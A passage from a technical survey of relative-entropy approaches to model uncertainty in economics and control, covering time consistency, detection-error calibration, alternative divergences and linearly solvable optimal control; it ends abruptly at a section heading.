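Even where the repair works, it requires what they call a form of commitment. She has to accept a limit that was set before the first toss and depends on what she would have received after tails. If tails had paid 0 instead of 1, the best plan would have put only 35 percent on the bet. Two people with the same model and the same options after heads would then act differently because their payoffs after tails differed, even though neither can now receive that payoff.

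Hansen and Sargent compare continuation entropy to a habit, since economists readily accept that past consumption affects what a person wants now. They concede that one can calculate a habit mechanically from past consumption, whereas continuation entropy comes from a forward-looking optimisation. They point out that fixing a limit for every future date is a commitment too, and that neither theory explains why anyone would make such a commitment.

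Epstein and Schneider describe what remains as a weaker form of consistency that covers only comparisons with the plan she has chosen. This is enough to predict what she does along that plan. Hansen and colleagues show that continuation entropy is redundant along it, because at a fixed θ it depends only on the current state, and that the penalty form gives the same decisions. The model is harder to believe as an account of what she doubts after the first toss.

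### The only rule that ignores timing

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, ask which rules for valuing a final payoff can be consistent at all when the probabilities are known. They assume that a higher payoff is never worth less, that a sure amount adds itself to the value, and three further conditions:

1. The value at the start depends only on the distribution of the final payoff.
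2. Replacing the final payoff by its value at a later date doesn't change its value at the start.
3. Any chance of a loss, with no chance of a gain, has a negative value.

If new independent randomness arrives at every date, the only rules that qualify are −θ log E[exp(−X/θ)], with the same θ throughout, and its limiting cases, the plain average and the worst outcome. θ can be negative for someone who likes risk. If the condition on sure amounts is dropped and monotonicity and continuity are somewhat strengthened, the qualifying rules are expected utility with any increasing utility function. Restoring the condition makes the utility exponential or linear, as in Strzalecki's proof.

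The proof uses coin tosses that win or lose a tiny amount. Some payment makes the decision maker just willing to accept such a toss, and someone with a suitable exponential utility function, or a limiting case of one, would need the same payment. By conditions 1 and 2, the decision maker is then just willing to play any number of these tosses in a row, with any stopping rule, and so is the person with exponential utility. Any bounded gamble is close to the final result of such a game for a suitable stopping rule, so the two people value every gamble alike.

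The limit form, or entropic value-at-risk, satisfies condition 1 but does not have this form for any positive, finite ε, so it can't be consistent. Lacker (2015) derives a matching result for divergences in *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences*. Among divergences that never increase when someone sees the outcome less precisely, and that meet a few technical conditions, only multiples of relative entropy satisfy the chain rule.

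Condition 1 is stronger than it looks, because it requires her to value two gambles with the same final odds equally even if she learns the result of one tomorrow and of the other in ten years. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that the theorem already holds with two periods. They then replace condition 1 with a weaker one that also lets the value depend on how information arrives, which makes many more rules consistent. She can pick almost any rule that depends only on the distribution, such as the limit form, apply it to the last step, apply the same or another rule to the resulting values one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

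With a limit of 0.1 nats at each step, a 75 percent chance of winning 1 is worth 0.543 if a single draw decides it, but 0.482 if two tosses decide it, as in the game above. Anyone who finds that difference unreasonable has a strong argument for the penalty form, but someone who accepts the difference, perhaps because she could use the early result, can keep a limit at each step.

### Learning that the model is wrong

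So far she has updated the probabilities of events but has not asked whether her reference model fits. If she takes the tosses to be fair and independent, her reference probability of tails on the next toss is still one half after ninety tails in a hundred tosses.

Hansen and colleagues limit discounted relative entropy so that the fear of misspecification can last. Under a finite limit on total relative entropy over an infinite future, the reference's forecasts would eventually merge with those of the true model, and the decision maker would have nothing left to fear. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.1 allows a coin to depart from the reference by about 0.001 nats on every toss forever. An endless record of tosses would reveal the departure, but a few hundred tosses probably wouldn't.

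Their doubt centres on a single model. In their 2022 paper, Hansen and Sargent instead give the decision-maker a family of "structured" models, each with a few parameters that she can interpret. In their example, consumption growth depends on a slowly changing state of the economy, and she is unsure how strong the effect is and how long it lasts. The parameters may also change over time. To make this family rectangular without the explosion described above, they limit the rate at which relative entropy builds up, not only its total. She then uses a penalty to guard against "unstructured" models near the family. The resulting preferences are dynamically consistent, and she can check whether she finds the worst structured model believable, as the statistician I. J. Good recommended in 1952. But the penalty rate stays fixed, however well or badly the family has predicted.

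Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the penalty rate change over time. The decision-maker has prior weights on her structured models and updates them by Bayes' rule. She calculates an action's value under each model in the penalty form, then averages these values using the weights. The penalty rate depends on how much better an unrestricted alternative fits the data than her best structured model does. This log-likelihood gap stays small compared with the number of observations if one of her models is right, but if they are all wrong it grows in proportion to that number, at a rate equal to the relative entropy of the truth from the nearest model. The gap per observation is therefore a sensible measure of how concerned she should be about misspecification.

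Lanzani calls someone who judges the evidence this way statistically sophisticated. If all her models are wrong and her behaviour settles, she eventually uses the penalty form around the models closest to the truth, at a rate that reflects how badly they fit. A more lenient person attributes too much of the misfit to chance and eventually trusts the closest wrong model completely. A more demanding person treats early failures as conclusive and eventually guards against every distribution that the true one doesn't rule out. Only the sophisticated type both avoids regret when one of her models is right and gets at least the payoff she could have guaranteed herself when none is.

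The decision maker's behaviour need not settle down. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models explain the results of a cautious monetary policy well. As the bank's concern about misspecification fades, it tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank returns to the cautious one. The theory also fits a finding about income tax by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky. About 40 percent of people hold beliefs that simplify the tax schedule to a straight line, but 20 percent fewer act on them, as one would expect if people partly distrust their own simplifications.

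If the penalty rate changes with the data, the decision maker may again be inconsistent, planning a bet at one rate and rejecting it at another. Lanzani avoids this problem by having her evaluate one period's action at a time, and assumes dynamic consistency only for bets on which model is true. Someone who has to plan years ahead would need to anticipate how her confidence will change.

Uncertainty also shrinks too quickly in some models. In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) study trading policies trained on simulated markets. Developers often make such a policy cautious by drawing an unknown parameter, such as the average return, at random for each simulated history. But the parameter is fixed within a history, so the policy gradually learns it. If the prior variance of the average return equals the variance of a single return, 99 observations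 reduce that prior variance to a hundredth of its original value. The policy then takes large positions based on its estimate, and in their tests it reacted slowly when the average return suddenly changed.

They instead let the parameter drift during each simulated history, so that on average the drift adds as much uncertainty as new observations remove. Policies trained this way adapted faster and did better in a large hedging study on real market data. The method takes an ordinary average over a model in which conditions can change, without using an adversary or relative entropy. In the simpler investment example, the policy trained with drift earned less than the one trained without it while the average return stayed the same.

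## Choosing the reference, the distance and the size of the limit

Most of the examples so far have used an arbitrary limit of 0.1 nats. Anyone who applies these rules has to decide how large ε or θ should be, which reference to use, and whether relative entropy is the right measure of departure. In the own-choice reading, experimenters can estimate the penalty rate from behaviour, for instance by varying how long people have to decide. In the worst-case reading, economists usually start from the decision-maker's data and ask which models those data could have ruled out.

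### Detection-error probabilities

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose using a statistical test to set the size of the limit. Suppose that the reference and the worst-case model are equally likely to have generated the data, and a statistician picks the model with the higher likelihood. The detection-error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one. It is one half if the models are identical, and it falls towards zero as the models become more different or the sample gets longer.

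A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.28 are 0.1 nats apart. A statistician who has to decide which of them was tossed picks the biased coin if fewer than about 39 percent of the tosses land heads. He is wrong 23 percent of the time with ten tosses and about 1 percent of the time with a hundred. A limit of 0.1 nats therefore seems reasonable for someone who has seen ten tosses, but it is hard to defend for someone who has seen a hundred.

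To set θ this way, an economist solves the decision problem at a trial value, finds the worst-case model, and calculates how often the test would fail to distinguish it from the reference. Lowering θ moves the worst case farther from the reference and makes errors rarer. The economist adjusts θ until the error probability reaches a chosen level, such as 10 percent.

Anderson and colleagues also derive a bound for cases where the exact probability is hard to calculate. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the worst-case model's likelihood divided by the reference's. The average error is

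½ E_p[min{exp(ℓ), 1}],

because the statistician errs under the reference when ℓ is positive, and the factor exp(ℓ) converts errors under the other model into an average under the reference. For any α between 0 and 1, min{x, 1} is at most x^α, so the error is at most ½ E_p[exp(αℓ)]. If the worst case shifts the mean of a normal shock by w standard deviations in each of T periods, the tightest bound comes from α = ½ and equals ½ exp(−w²T/8). In that case there is also an exact formula, which QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* gives as Φ(−|w|√T/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound is fairly loose. When the true error probability is 10 percent, it gives 22 percent.

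### Confidence regions

A more familiar method uses a theorem that Samuel Wilks proved in 1938. If a distribution q generates n independent observations with frequencies p̂, then 2n KL(p̂‖q) has approximately a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each free probability. A coin has one free probability, and 95 percent of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom lies below 3.84. The 95 percent confidence region therefore contains every q with

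KL(p̂‖q) ≤ 3.84/(2n),

which is about 0.019 nats for 100 observations. If half the tosses land heads, the region runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, the same as the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side. The small-departure formula explains the match, since σ√(2ε) is 1.96σ/√n when ε is 3.84/(2n). By this standard, 0.1 nats is the right limit for someone who has seen about 19 tosses.

The region grows with the number of outcomes. A distribution over ten outcomes has nine free probabilities, which raises ε to 0.085 for the same 100 observations and puts the worst case about 4.1 standard errors below the mean. That limit covers the whole distribution at once. Someone valuing a single bet needs less protection, and an ε of 0.019 is enough in large samples.

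The two methods give similar answers. With normal shocks, a model at the edge of the 95 percent interval has a detection-error probability of 16 percent, and a detection-error probability of 10 percent corresponds to a 99 percent interval.

They also share a weakness, because both measure only how much can be learned from a limited sample. With 100,000 observations the confidence limit falls to about 0.00002 nats, but conditions may have changed since the sample was collected, making the model wrong in a way that the sample can't show. Anderson and colleagues partly avoid the problem by assuming that the decision-maker never uses new data to improve her model, because she discounts the future and the data that could settle her doubts would take too long to arrive.

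### How much doubt do stock prices imply?

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, apply the detection test to a long-standing puzzle about stock prices. In QuantEcon's figures from the paper, stocks returned an average of 2.27 percent a quarter and safe assets 0.32 percent. The difference had a standard deviation of 7.67 percent, so the reward per unit of risk, or Sharpe ratio, was about 0.25. Consumers who trust their model will demand that much only if they are extraordinarily averse to risk, with a relative risk aversion, γ, of about 50 if shocks to consumption are permanent and about 250 if consumption returns to a steady trend. (QuantEcon's text gives 75 for the second case, but its table implies well over 200.) Robert Lucas objected in 2003 that nobody has found values of 50 or 100 in people's portfolios, insurance or wages.

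These consumers make the same choices as people with logarithmic utility who doubt their model of consumption growth, with

θ = 1/[(1 − β)(γ − 1)],

where the discount factor β is 0.995 a quarter. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, calculates the exact error probabilities for a record of 235 quarters. They are 3.0 percent for permanent shocks and 2.8 percent for the steady trend. The two models need very different amounts of risk aversion to explain stock prices, but almost the same amount of doubt.

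There is a good argument for holding the error probability fixed, rather than θ, when comparing models. At an error probability of 10 percent, θ is 5.98 with permanent shocks and 1.20 with the steady trend. An economist who used 5.98 in the second model would unintentionally make the consumer far less worried.

It is less clear that an error probability of 3 percent represents moderate doubt. The table uses QuantEcon's formulas for the model with permanent shocks. The odds measure how strongly a typical record of 235 quarters would favour the reference if the reference were true.

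| Detection-error probability | Typical odds for the reference | Matching confidence level | γ | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 7 to 1 | 95% | 27 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 27 to 1 | 99% | 34 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 220 to 1 | 99.9% | 44 | 0.22 |
| 3% | 1,200 to 1 | 99.98% | 50 | 0.25 |

Doubt at the 10 percent level explains about two thirds of the observed ratio, so Barillas and colleagues are fair to say that plausible error probabilities bring prices near the required level. But to explain the whole ratio, consumers have to guard against a model that their own data would typically count against by more than a thousand to one. Applications of this kind also usually assume that the reference is true and that the consumer's fears are, in the words of Anderson and colleagues, "just in his head".

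The feared model is not outlandish in economic terms. At the 3 percent level, it lowers expected consumption growth from 0.50 to 0.37 percent per quarter. The difference is hard to notice in any one year, but after 60 years it lowers expected consumption by about 25 percent. At the 10 percent level, under the penalty form, a consumer would permanently give up about 8 percent of her consumption to be rid of her doubts, but only a quarter of a percent to be rid of the fluctuations themselves. Under the limit form, she would give up about twice as much to be rid of her doubts.

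### Does anyone believe the worst case?

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims accepts worst-case rules only as shortcuts. A central bank that follows one acts as if the worst-case distribution were its opinion about the economy, so Sims thinks the bank should examine that distribution and discard it if it obviously makes no sense. A consumer buying a washing machine may need a shortcut, but a central bank has time to work out what it believes. Sims sees no reason to advise policymakers to violate the sure-thing principle on purpose.

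The point about the sure-thing principle applies only to the limit form, because the penalty form satisfies the principle by Strzalecki's theorem. The point about beliefs applies to both forms, because the worst-case probability of heads depends on which side she bets on, and nobody's considered opinion of a coin depends on their bet.

Hansen and Sargent can reply that she doesn't have to believe the worst case, because it is only a means of choosing cautiously. They describe the problem as a trade-off between best guesses and the bad outcomes that might follow if they are wrong, and they suggest calling such choices "prudent" rather than "rational". This explains why the worst case can differ from her beliefs, but not why it should influence her so much. The detection test helps a little by showing that her data don't refute the worst case, but ten tosses also can't refute a coin that favours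 her by the same amount.

Sims's other complaint is that these methods deal with minor uncertainties and leave out major ones. The monetary policy papers he discusses allowed for errors in the coefficients of a linear approximation. But their models assumed answers to whether steady inflation affects output in the long run and whether deflation could escape the central bank's control once interest rates neared zero, and Sims thought economists knew much less about both questions.

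Sims supports this with a simple calculation. Suppose a policymaker chooses x to bring ax as close as possible to a target y, but is unsure of the effect a, which has mean 1 and variance 0.25. Her best choice is x = y/1.25, or 0.8y, so if the target is usually 10, she should usually set x to 8 rather than 10. But economists often write their models in terms of deviations from normal levels, and treat the normal x of 10 as given. With such a model, they would find only that she should raise x by 0.8 rather than 1 when the target rises to 11. They would miss the larger adjustment, which is to lower the normal level of x from 10 to 8.

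Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues quote a similar warning from the statistician George Box, who wrote in 1976 that it is wrong to worry about mice when there are tigers abroad. Christensen responds to the concern about simple linear models with a richer reference, which averages several forecasting models with weights that depend on the state of the economy. The worst case then has a much fatter lower tail for consumption growth in bad times than in good ones, whereas in a linear model with normal shocks it is typically the same shift at all times. A richer reference is an improvement, but an economist has to build it, because no limit on relative entropy will add deflationary spirals to a model that cannot produce them.

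Christensen proves that an observer can't recover both the reference and the preference parameters from a person's behaviour, even with full knowledge of the worst case. For example, someone who treats heads as having probability 0.28 may have a reference of 0.5 and a θ of 1.06, or a more pessimistic reference of 0.4 and a θ of 1.86.

### Which direction does the statistical argument support?

Wilks's theorem uses KL(p̂‖q), with the observed frequencies first, but the worst-case rules use KL(q‖p), with the reference second. The same mismatch affects a 2021 theorem by Bart Van Parys, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn, which is the best-known statistical argument for limiting relative entropy.

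In their setting, stated here for utilities rather than costs, a decision-maker sees the frequencies p̂ of n independent observations and assigns a value to an act. She is disappointed if the act's true expected utility is below that value. She wants the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as exp(−εn) as n grows, whatever the true distribution. Among the rules that achieve this, she wants the one that assigns the highest values, so that she is no more cautious than necessary.

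Sanov's theorem gives the answer. If the truth is q, the chance of seeing frequencies close to p̂ is roughly exp(−n KL(p̂‖q)). Suppose she assigns an act more than its expected utility under some q with KL(p̂‖q) < ε. If q is the truth, she will see frequencies like p̂, and be disappointed, with a probability that shrinks more slowly than she allows. She therefore has to guard against every such q. She can ignore distributions farther away, because they would produce frequencies like p̂ too rarely to matter. The best rule is

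min over KL(p̂‖q) ≤ ε of E_q[u].

This is a limit form with the direction reversed. For a fair coin and a limit of 0.1 nats, the reversal barely matters, since the worst probability of heads is 0.287 instead of 0.280. It matters a great deal for outcomes that haven't occurred yet. If none of 100 observations is a crash, a reversed limit of 0.019 nats still allows a crash probability of up to 1.9 percent, whereas the usual direction allows only zero.

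Much of the mathematics from earlier sections does not apply to the reversed form. In the worst case, the adversary multiplies p(x) by a factor proportional to 1/(u(x) + ν), where ν is a constant, instead of tilting it exponentially. The chain rule weights later departures by p, while expected utility weights later payoffs by q, so the backward calculation that made the penalty form dynamically consistent no longer works. Strzalecki's axioms support the usual direction, but as a penalty rather than a limit. The strongest statistical argument and the strongest axiomatic argument for relative entropy therefore support different rules, and neither supports the limit that Hansen and Sargent proposed in 2001.

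The usual direction measures how fast evidence against a wrong reference builds up, so it suits someone who wonders how long an error in her model could go unnoticed. The detection-error probability is symmetric in the two models, so it favours neither direction. When the departure is only a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, as in the stock-market example, relative entropy is the same in both directions.

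The theorem also doesn't determine how large ε should be. A confidence region keeps the chance of error at 5 percent and shrinks as the data accumulate. Van Parys and his co-authors hold ε fixed, so the probability of disappointment falls exponentially with the sample size, but the decision-maker is as cautious after a million observations as after a hundred.

### Several reference models

A person with several reasonable models may not want to choose one as the reference. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues let her hold a set P of "structured" models, each with some scientific motivation, and penalize the adversary for his relative entropy from the nearest of them. Because the order of two minimisations doesn't matter, an act's value is

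V(f) = min over p in P of {−θ log E_p[exp(−u(f)/θ)]}.

The decision maker calculates the penalty form around each model and uses the lowest value. Suppose the market has a 50 percent chance of rising under one model and a 60 percent chance under another. At θ = 1.06, a bet on a rise is worth 0.386 under the first and 0.484 under the second, so she values it at 0.386. The values for a bet on a fall are 0.386 and 0.297, so she values it at 0.297. With a single model, the rule reduces to multiplier preferences. If θ is infinite, she considers only her own models, and the rule becomes the max-min rule over P. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues interpret this case as indifference to misspecification.

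This rule gives her no way to express that one forecast seems more credible than another. Hashidate studies a version in which she puts weights μ(p) on the models and doubts those too. Let θ₁ be the penalty rate on departures from a model and θ₂ the rate on departures from the weights. She first calculates each model's value v_p in the penalty form at rate θ₁, and then combines them at rate θ₂:

V(f) = −θ₂ log Σ μ(p) exp(−v_p/θ₂).

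If both rates equal θ, then exp(−v_p/θ) equals E_p[exp(−u/θ)]. Averaging this over the models with weights μ gives the expectation of exp(−u/θ) under the average forecast, Σ μ(p) p. Her two doubts therefore reduce to a single penalty on relative entropy from that forecast, for any models and weights.

A single penalty on the relative entropy of models and outcomes together can replace separate penalties on the models and the weights only when their rates, θ₁ and θ₂, are equal. By the chain rule, the joint relative entropy is the sum of a part for the weights and a part for the models, so a single penalty rate multiplies both. That rate would have to equal θ₂ when the adversary changes only the weights and θ₁ when he changes only the models.

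Unequal rates affect choices. Suppose two equally weighted models give a boom chances of 40 percent and 10 percent, and both give a strike a 25 percent chance. The average probability of each event is then 25 percent. With θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0.2, a bet that pays 1 on a boom is worth 0.171 and one that pays 1 on a strike is worth 0.207. With both rates at 2, each bet would be worth 0.207. For small stakes, the decision maker's caution about an act reflects both rates, and θ₂ counts for more when disagreement between the models accounts for more of the act's variance. An observer can therefore estimate the two rates separately by comparing her valuations of bets on which the models agree and bets on which they disagree. Hashidate also shows that, within a standard family of divergences, only relative entropy lets the two doubts merge into one.

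Equal rates are convenient, but there is a good reason to avoid them when time steps are short. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, note that changing the weights on models affects utility less over a short period than over a long one but has the same relative entropy. Suppose growth adds either 2 or 0 to utility over a year, with equal weights, and the penalty rate on the weights is 1. Judged over the whole year, growth is worth 0.566. If the decision-maker instead applies the same rate to each month separately and ignores what she learns along the way, the twelve values add up to 0.958. This is close to the plain average of 1, so shortening the period has removed almost all the effect of her doubts about the weights.

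Hansen and Miao suggest making the rate on the weights proportional to the length of the period, which restores the 0.566. The rate for doubts about each model can stay the same, because the effect of random shocks already shrinks in the right proportion. The two rates then differ, so the single penalty no longer applies. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) uses detection calculations to guide a similar adjustment.

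### Other distances

Suppose an investor holds an asset that gives her a utility of 1 if a market index ends the year at 110, 0 if it ends at 100, and −9 if it crashes to 50. Her reference distribution gives the first two outcomes equal probabilities and a crash a probability of either 0 or 1 percent. The table compares five ways of measuring the distance between the adversary's distribution and the reference. Each limit is just large enough for him to lower the probability of 110 from 0.5 to 0.28 if 110 and 100 were the only possible outcomes.

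| Measure of departure | Limit | Crash probability 0 | Crash probability 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (expected utility) | – | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Relative entropy, KL(q‖p) | 0.100 | 0.28 | −0.29 |
| Reversed relative entropy, KL(p‖q) | 0.108 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Chi-squared, ½ Σ (q−p)²/p | 0.097 | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| Total variation (probability moved) | 0.22 | −1.70 | −1.80 |
| Wasserstein (probability moved × distance) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

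Under the usual relative entropy, a 1 percent crash probability in the reference lowers the asset's value by 0.57, about six times as much as it lowers expected utility. The adversary can raise that 1 percent to 7.8 percent, but can't raise a probability of zero. Even a crash probability of 0.1 percent lowers the value to 0.10. An investor couldn't distinguish 0.1 percent from zero with a century of annual returns, so the result depends heavily on the part of the reference that the investor knows least about.

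A chi-squared limit also ignores disasters to which the reference gives zero probability, but it is less sensitive to rare disasters that the reference includes. The adversary's reweighting is linear in utility rather than exponential, and he can raise the 1 percent probability only to 4.9 percent. Unless he reduces some probability to zero, the worst case is exactly the mean minus σ√(2ε). It is therefore finite for any loss with a finite variance, including heavy-tailed losses for which the relative-entropy rules give minus infinity.

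Total variation has the opposite problem. The adversary can move 22 percent of the probability to the crash whatever probability the reference gives it, even zero. Any disaster she can imagine will then dominate her decision, and she has to decide which disasters to include.

With the Wasserstein distance, the adversary can always put some probability on a crash, but moving it that far uses more of his limit. In the table, one unit of distance is 10 index points, so he can move only 4.4 percent of the probability from 100 to 50. The answer depends on how distance is defined and in what units. If she measured distance by the difference in utility, he could lower the expected utility of every option by the same 0.22, provided that he could move probability to bad enough outcomes, and her ranking would be the same as under expected utility.

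*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* proposes using the Wasserstein distance because a relative-entropy limit ignores outcomes to which the reference gives zero probability. In one test, the loss from such an outcome, a disaster, rises from 50 to 1,000. The worst-case loss doesn't change under a relative-entropy limit, but rises by 807.5 under a Wasserstein limit. The paper then makes the limit proportional to the decision-maker's uncertainty about which of several hidden conditions she faces, measured by the entropy of her beliefs, so she becomes less cautious as she learns.

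The paper's main illustration shows little benefit from the extra caution. An agent can either sprint across a bridge, which gains 100 in good conditions and loses 1,000 in bad ones, or crawl across safely but lose some utility. It starts to sprint when the probability of good conditions reaches 98.3 percent. But at that point the Wasserstein limit lowers the value of both actions by the same amount, so an agent that only maximised expected utility would switch at the same probability. Part of the original problem also returns, because the limit falls to zero as the agent becomes certain of the conditions. An agent that is certain but mistaken then has no protection against a disaster that its model rules out.

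## Control problems with a relative-entropy penalty

A controller steers a system over time, for instance by keeping a robot arm on course at low cost. This is hard because each action changes what the controller will face later. A relative-entropy penalty can make the problem much easier, which is one reason engineers use both readings. Engineers usually minimise cost rather than maximise utility, so the signs flip. The controller minimises expected cost plus the penalty in the own-choice reading, while the adversary maximises expected cost minus the penalty in the worst-case reading.

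### Paying to change the default dynamics

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, lets the controller choose the probabilities of the next state directly. If the controller does nothing, the system moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′|x). Being in x costs c(x), and changing the probabilities to q(x′|x) costs λ per nat. Let v(x) be the cost-to-go, the lowest expected total cost from x onwards. Then

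v(x) = c(x) + min over q of {Σ q(x′|x) v(x′) + λ KL(q(·|x)‖p(·|x))}.

Engineers call this a Bellman equation. It expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it, and solving one normally means searching over actions at every state. Here the variational formula does the search:

v(x) = c(x) − λ log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)/λ).

Now define z(x) = exp(−v(x)/λ), which Todorov calls the desirability of x. Dividing the equation by −λ and taking exponentials gives

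z(x) = exp(−c(x)/λ) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

This equation is linear in z, so a problem with n states becomes n linear equations. The best transition probabilities are an exponential tilt of the default, proportional to p(x′|x) z(x′).

For example, a robot in a corridor can be far from its charging dock, near it, or at it. Left alone, it stays far or moves near with equal probability, and from near it moves to the dock or back to far with equal probability. Each step before it docks costs 1, and control costs 1 per bit, so λ is 1/log 2 and exp(−1/λ) is exactly ½. The dock has z = 1, and the other two equations are

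z(far) = ½ [½ z(far) + ½ z(near)]
z(near) = ½ [½ z(far) + ½].

The first equation gives z(far) = z(near)/3. Substituting this into the second equation gives z(near) = 3/11, so z(far) = 1/11. The costs-to-go are the base-2 logarithms of 11/3 for near and 11 for far.

| Start | No control | Always move towards the dock | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 6 | 4 | 3.46 |
| Near | 4 | 2 | 1.87 |

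The best controller moves the robot to the dock with probability 11/12 when it is near, but moves it forward with probability only 3/4 when it is far. A wrong move is worse near the dock, so avoiding one there justifies a larger relative-entropy penalty.

The desirability is also an average over whole runs of the uncontrolled system, z(x) = E_p[exp(−total cost/λ)]. In the example, exp(−total cost/λ) is 1/2 raised to the number of steps, and its average over uncontrolled runs that start far away is 1/11. Under the best control, the probability of a run is its default probability times exp(−total cost/λ), divided by z. The run straight to the dock has a default probability of 1/4 and takes two steps, so its probability rises to 1/4 × 1/4 × 11, or 11/16. The formula for a run's probability is Bayes' rule, with the default dynamics as the prior and exp(−total cost/λ) as the likelihood. *Optimal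 control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) uses this connection to apply statistical inference methods to control.

Todorov tested the linear method by finding shortest paths in a map of about 190,000 internet routers, where it was about five times as fast as ordinary dynamic programming. Linearity also makes solutions reusable. If two problems differ only in their final costs, a weighted sum of their desirabilities solves a third problem without new optimisation.

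### Continuous time and the price of noise

Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, used the same change of variable for systems that move continuously. Suppose x drifts at rate b + u, where u is the control, and noise adds variance ν per unit of time. Control costs ½Ru² per unit of time and the state costs V. Writing J for the cost-to-go and J′ for its slope in x, the Bellman equation becomes

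−∂J/∂t = V + bJ′ + ½νJ″ − J′²/(2R).

Substituting J = −λ log ψ produces two terms in (ψ′/ψ)², one from the noise and one from the control, with a combined coefficient of ½(νλ − λ²/R). They cancel if λ = Rν, and multiplying the remaining terms by ψ gives a linear equation. Relative entropy explains this condition. Shifting the drift by u for a short time h produces a relative entropy of u²h/(2ν) nats from the uncontrolled process, and multiplying this by Rν gives ½Ru²h, the usual quadratic control cost.

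Noise can change the best controller's actions as well as its performance. In one of Kappen's examples, a particle has to pass through one of two narrow slits, at −1 and 1, after a time T. With R = ν = 1, the best control at position x is (tanh(x/T) − x)/T. At x = 0.5 with T = 2, this is −0.13, so the controller steers back towards the middle, and the noise affects which slit it later aims for. With T = 0.5, the control is 0.52, so the controller steers towards the nearer slit. Without noise, it would head for the nearer slit from the start.

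*The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) restates that the best control can be written as an average over random noise. To estimate it, an engineer simulates the uncontrolled system many times and averages the initial random pushes, giving more weight to runs that turned out well. This works badly if very few uncontrolled runs succeed. In another of Kappen's problems with slits, 100,000 plain simulations left errors of up to about 6 in the cost-to-go. Steering the simulations towards likely solutions, and correcting the weights for the steering, reduced the largest error to about 0.1 with 100 runs for each starting point.

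### What the linear form requires

The state cost can take any form, but the control cost must be relative entropy or its quadratic counterpart. The controls and the noise must also be interchangeable, meaning that anything the controller can do could also happen by chance, and vice versa (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012, *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*). A car that a gust can push sideways doesn't meet this requirement, because its controls only steer and accelerate. Todorov considers this requirement a more serious limitation than the restriction on the control cost.

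The control cost also has to rise as the noise falls, because R = λ/ν. With several controls, the same λ must apply to all of them, so the control cost must be high in the directions where there is little noise. Engineers have no general reason to expect this of a real machine, but *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) assumes it.

Discounting also makes the equation nonlinear. If the controller multiplies future costs by γ at each step, z(x′) becomes z(x′)^γ. Todorov obtains linear equations for problems with a fixed horizon, problems that end at a goal, and problems with long-run average cost, but not for discounted cost.

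### A cautious controller and its adversary

In the worst-case reading, the controller pays nothing for unusual actions but distrusts the model of the noise. Suppose a system starts at distance x from its target and ends at x + u + w, where u is the control and w is normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The total cost is C = ½ru² + ½Q(x + u + w)². An adversary can change the distribution of w at a price of θ per nat. By the variational formula, the most he can achieve is

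max over q of {E_q[C] − θ KL(q‖p)} = θ log E_p[exp(C/θ)].

The right-hand side is the risk-sensitive criterion that Jacobson studied. Aversion to risk and doubt about the model therefore lead to the same control, just as they lead to the same choices among lotteries. (Many control papers, including *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (2025), write θ for what is 1/θ here.)

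With normal noise, the criterion works out as

½ru² + ½Q̃(x + u)² − (θ/2) log(1 − Qσ²/θ), where Q̃ = Q/(1 − Qσ²/θ).

The best control is u = −Q̃x/(r + Q̃), which is still proportional to x. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, shows that the best control remains linear over many steps. In the table, Q, r and σ² are all 1.

| θ | Weight Q̃ | Share of the distance corrected | Criterion at x = 1 |
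|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 1.03 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 1.05 | 21 | 95% | 2.08 |
| 1 or less | – | – | Infinite |

A controller who trusts the model corrects half the distance to the target, however noisy the system is. One who doubts the model corrects more when the noise is larger, because the adversary can then shift the outcome further for the same relative entropy. At θ = 2, the adversary doubles both the variance of the noise and the average distance from the target remaining after the controller's correction.

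Jacobson's two games without randomness follow from the same algebra. In the first, an opponent chooses w in place of the noise and incurs a penalty of θw²/(2σ²). His best choice makes the final cost ½Q̃(x + u)², so the controller acts as before. In the second, the other player chooses w to help the controller, under the same penalty, and the minus sign in Q̃ becomes a plus. At θ = 2, the controller then corrects only 40 percent of the distance and leaves part of the correction to the helper.

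Hansen and colleagues show that the risk-sensitive problem and the game also share a Bellman equation for nonlinear systems in continuous time. In this setting, the adversary can change the drift but not the volatility, because a continuous record would immediately reveal a different volatility. He can still widen the spread of outcomes over time by pushing the system farther in whichever direction it has already strayed.

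The adversary's best push is proportional to the slope of the value function, which shows which small changes in the state do the most harm. In reinforcement learning, the agent has only a rough estimate of that slope. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (Qi, 2025) therefore lets the adversary distort the slope as well, and proves that the value function in a linear-quadratic problem is then no longer quadratic.

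### The breakdown point

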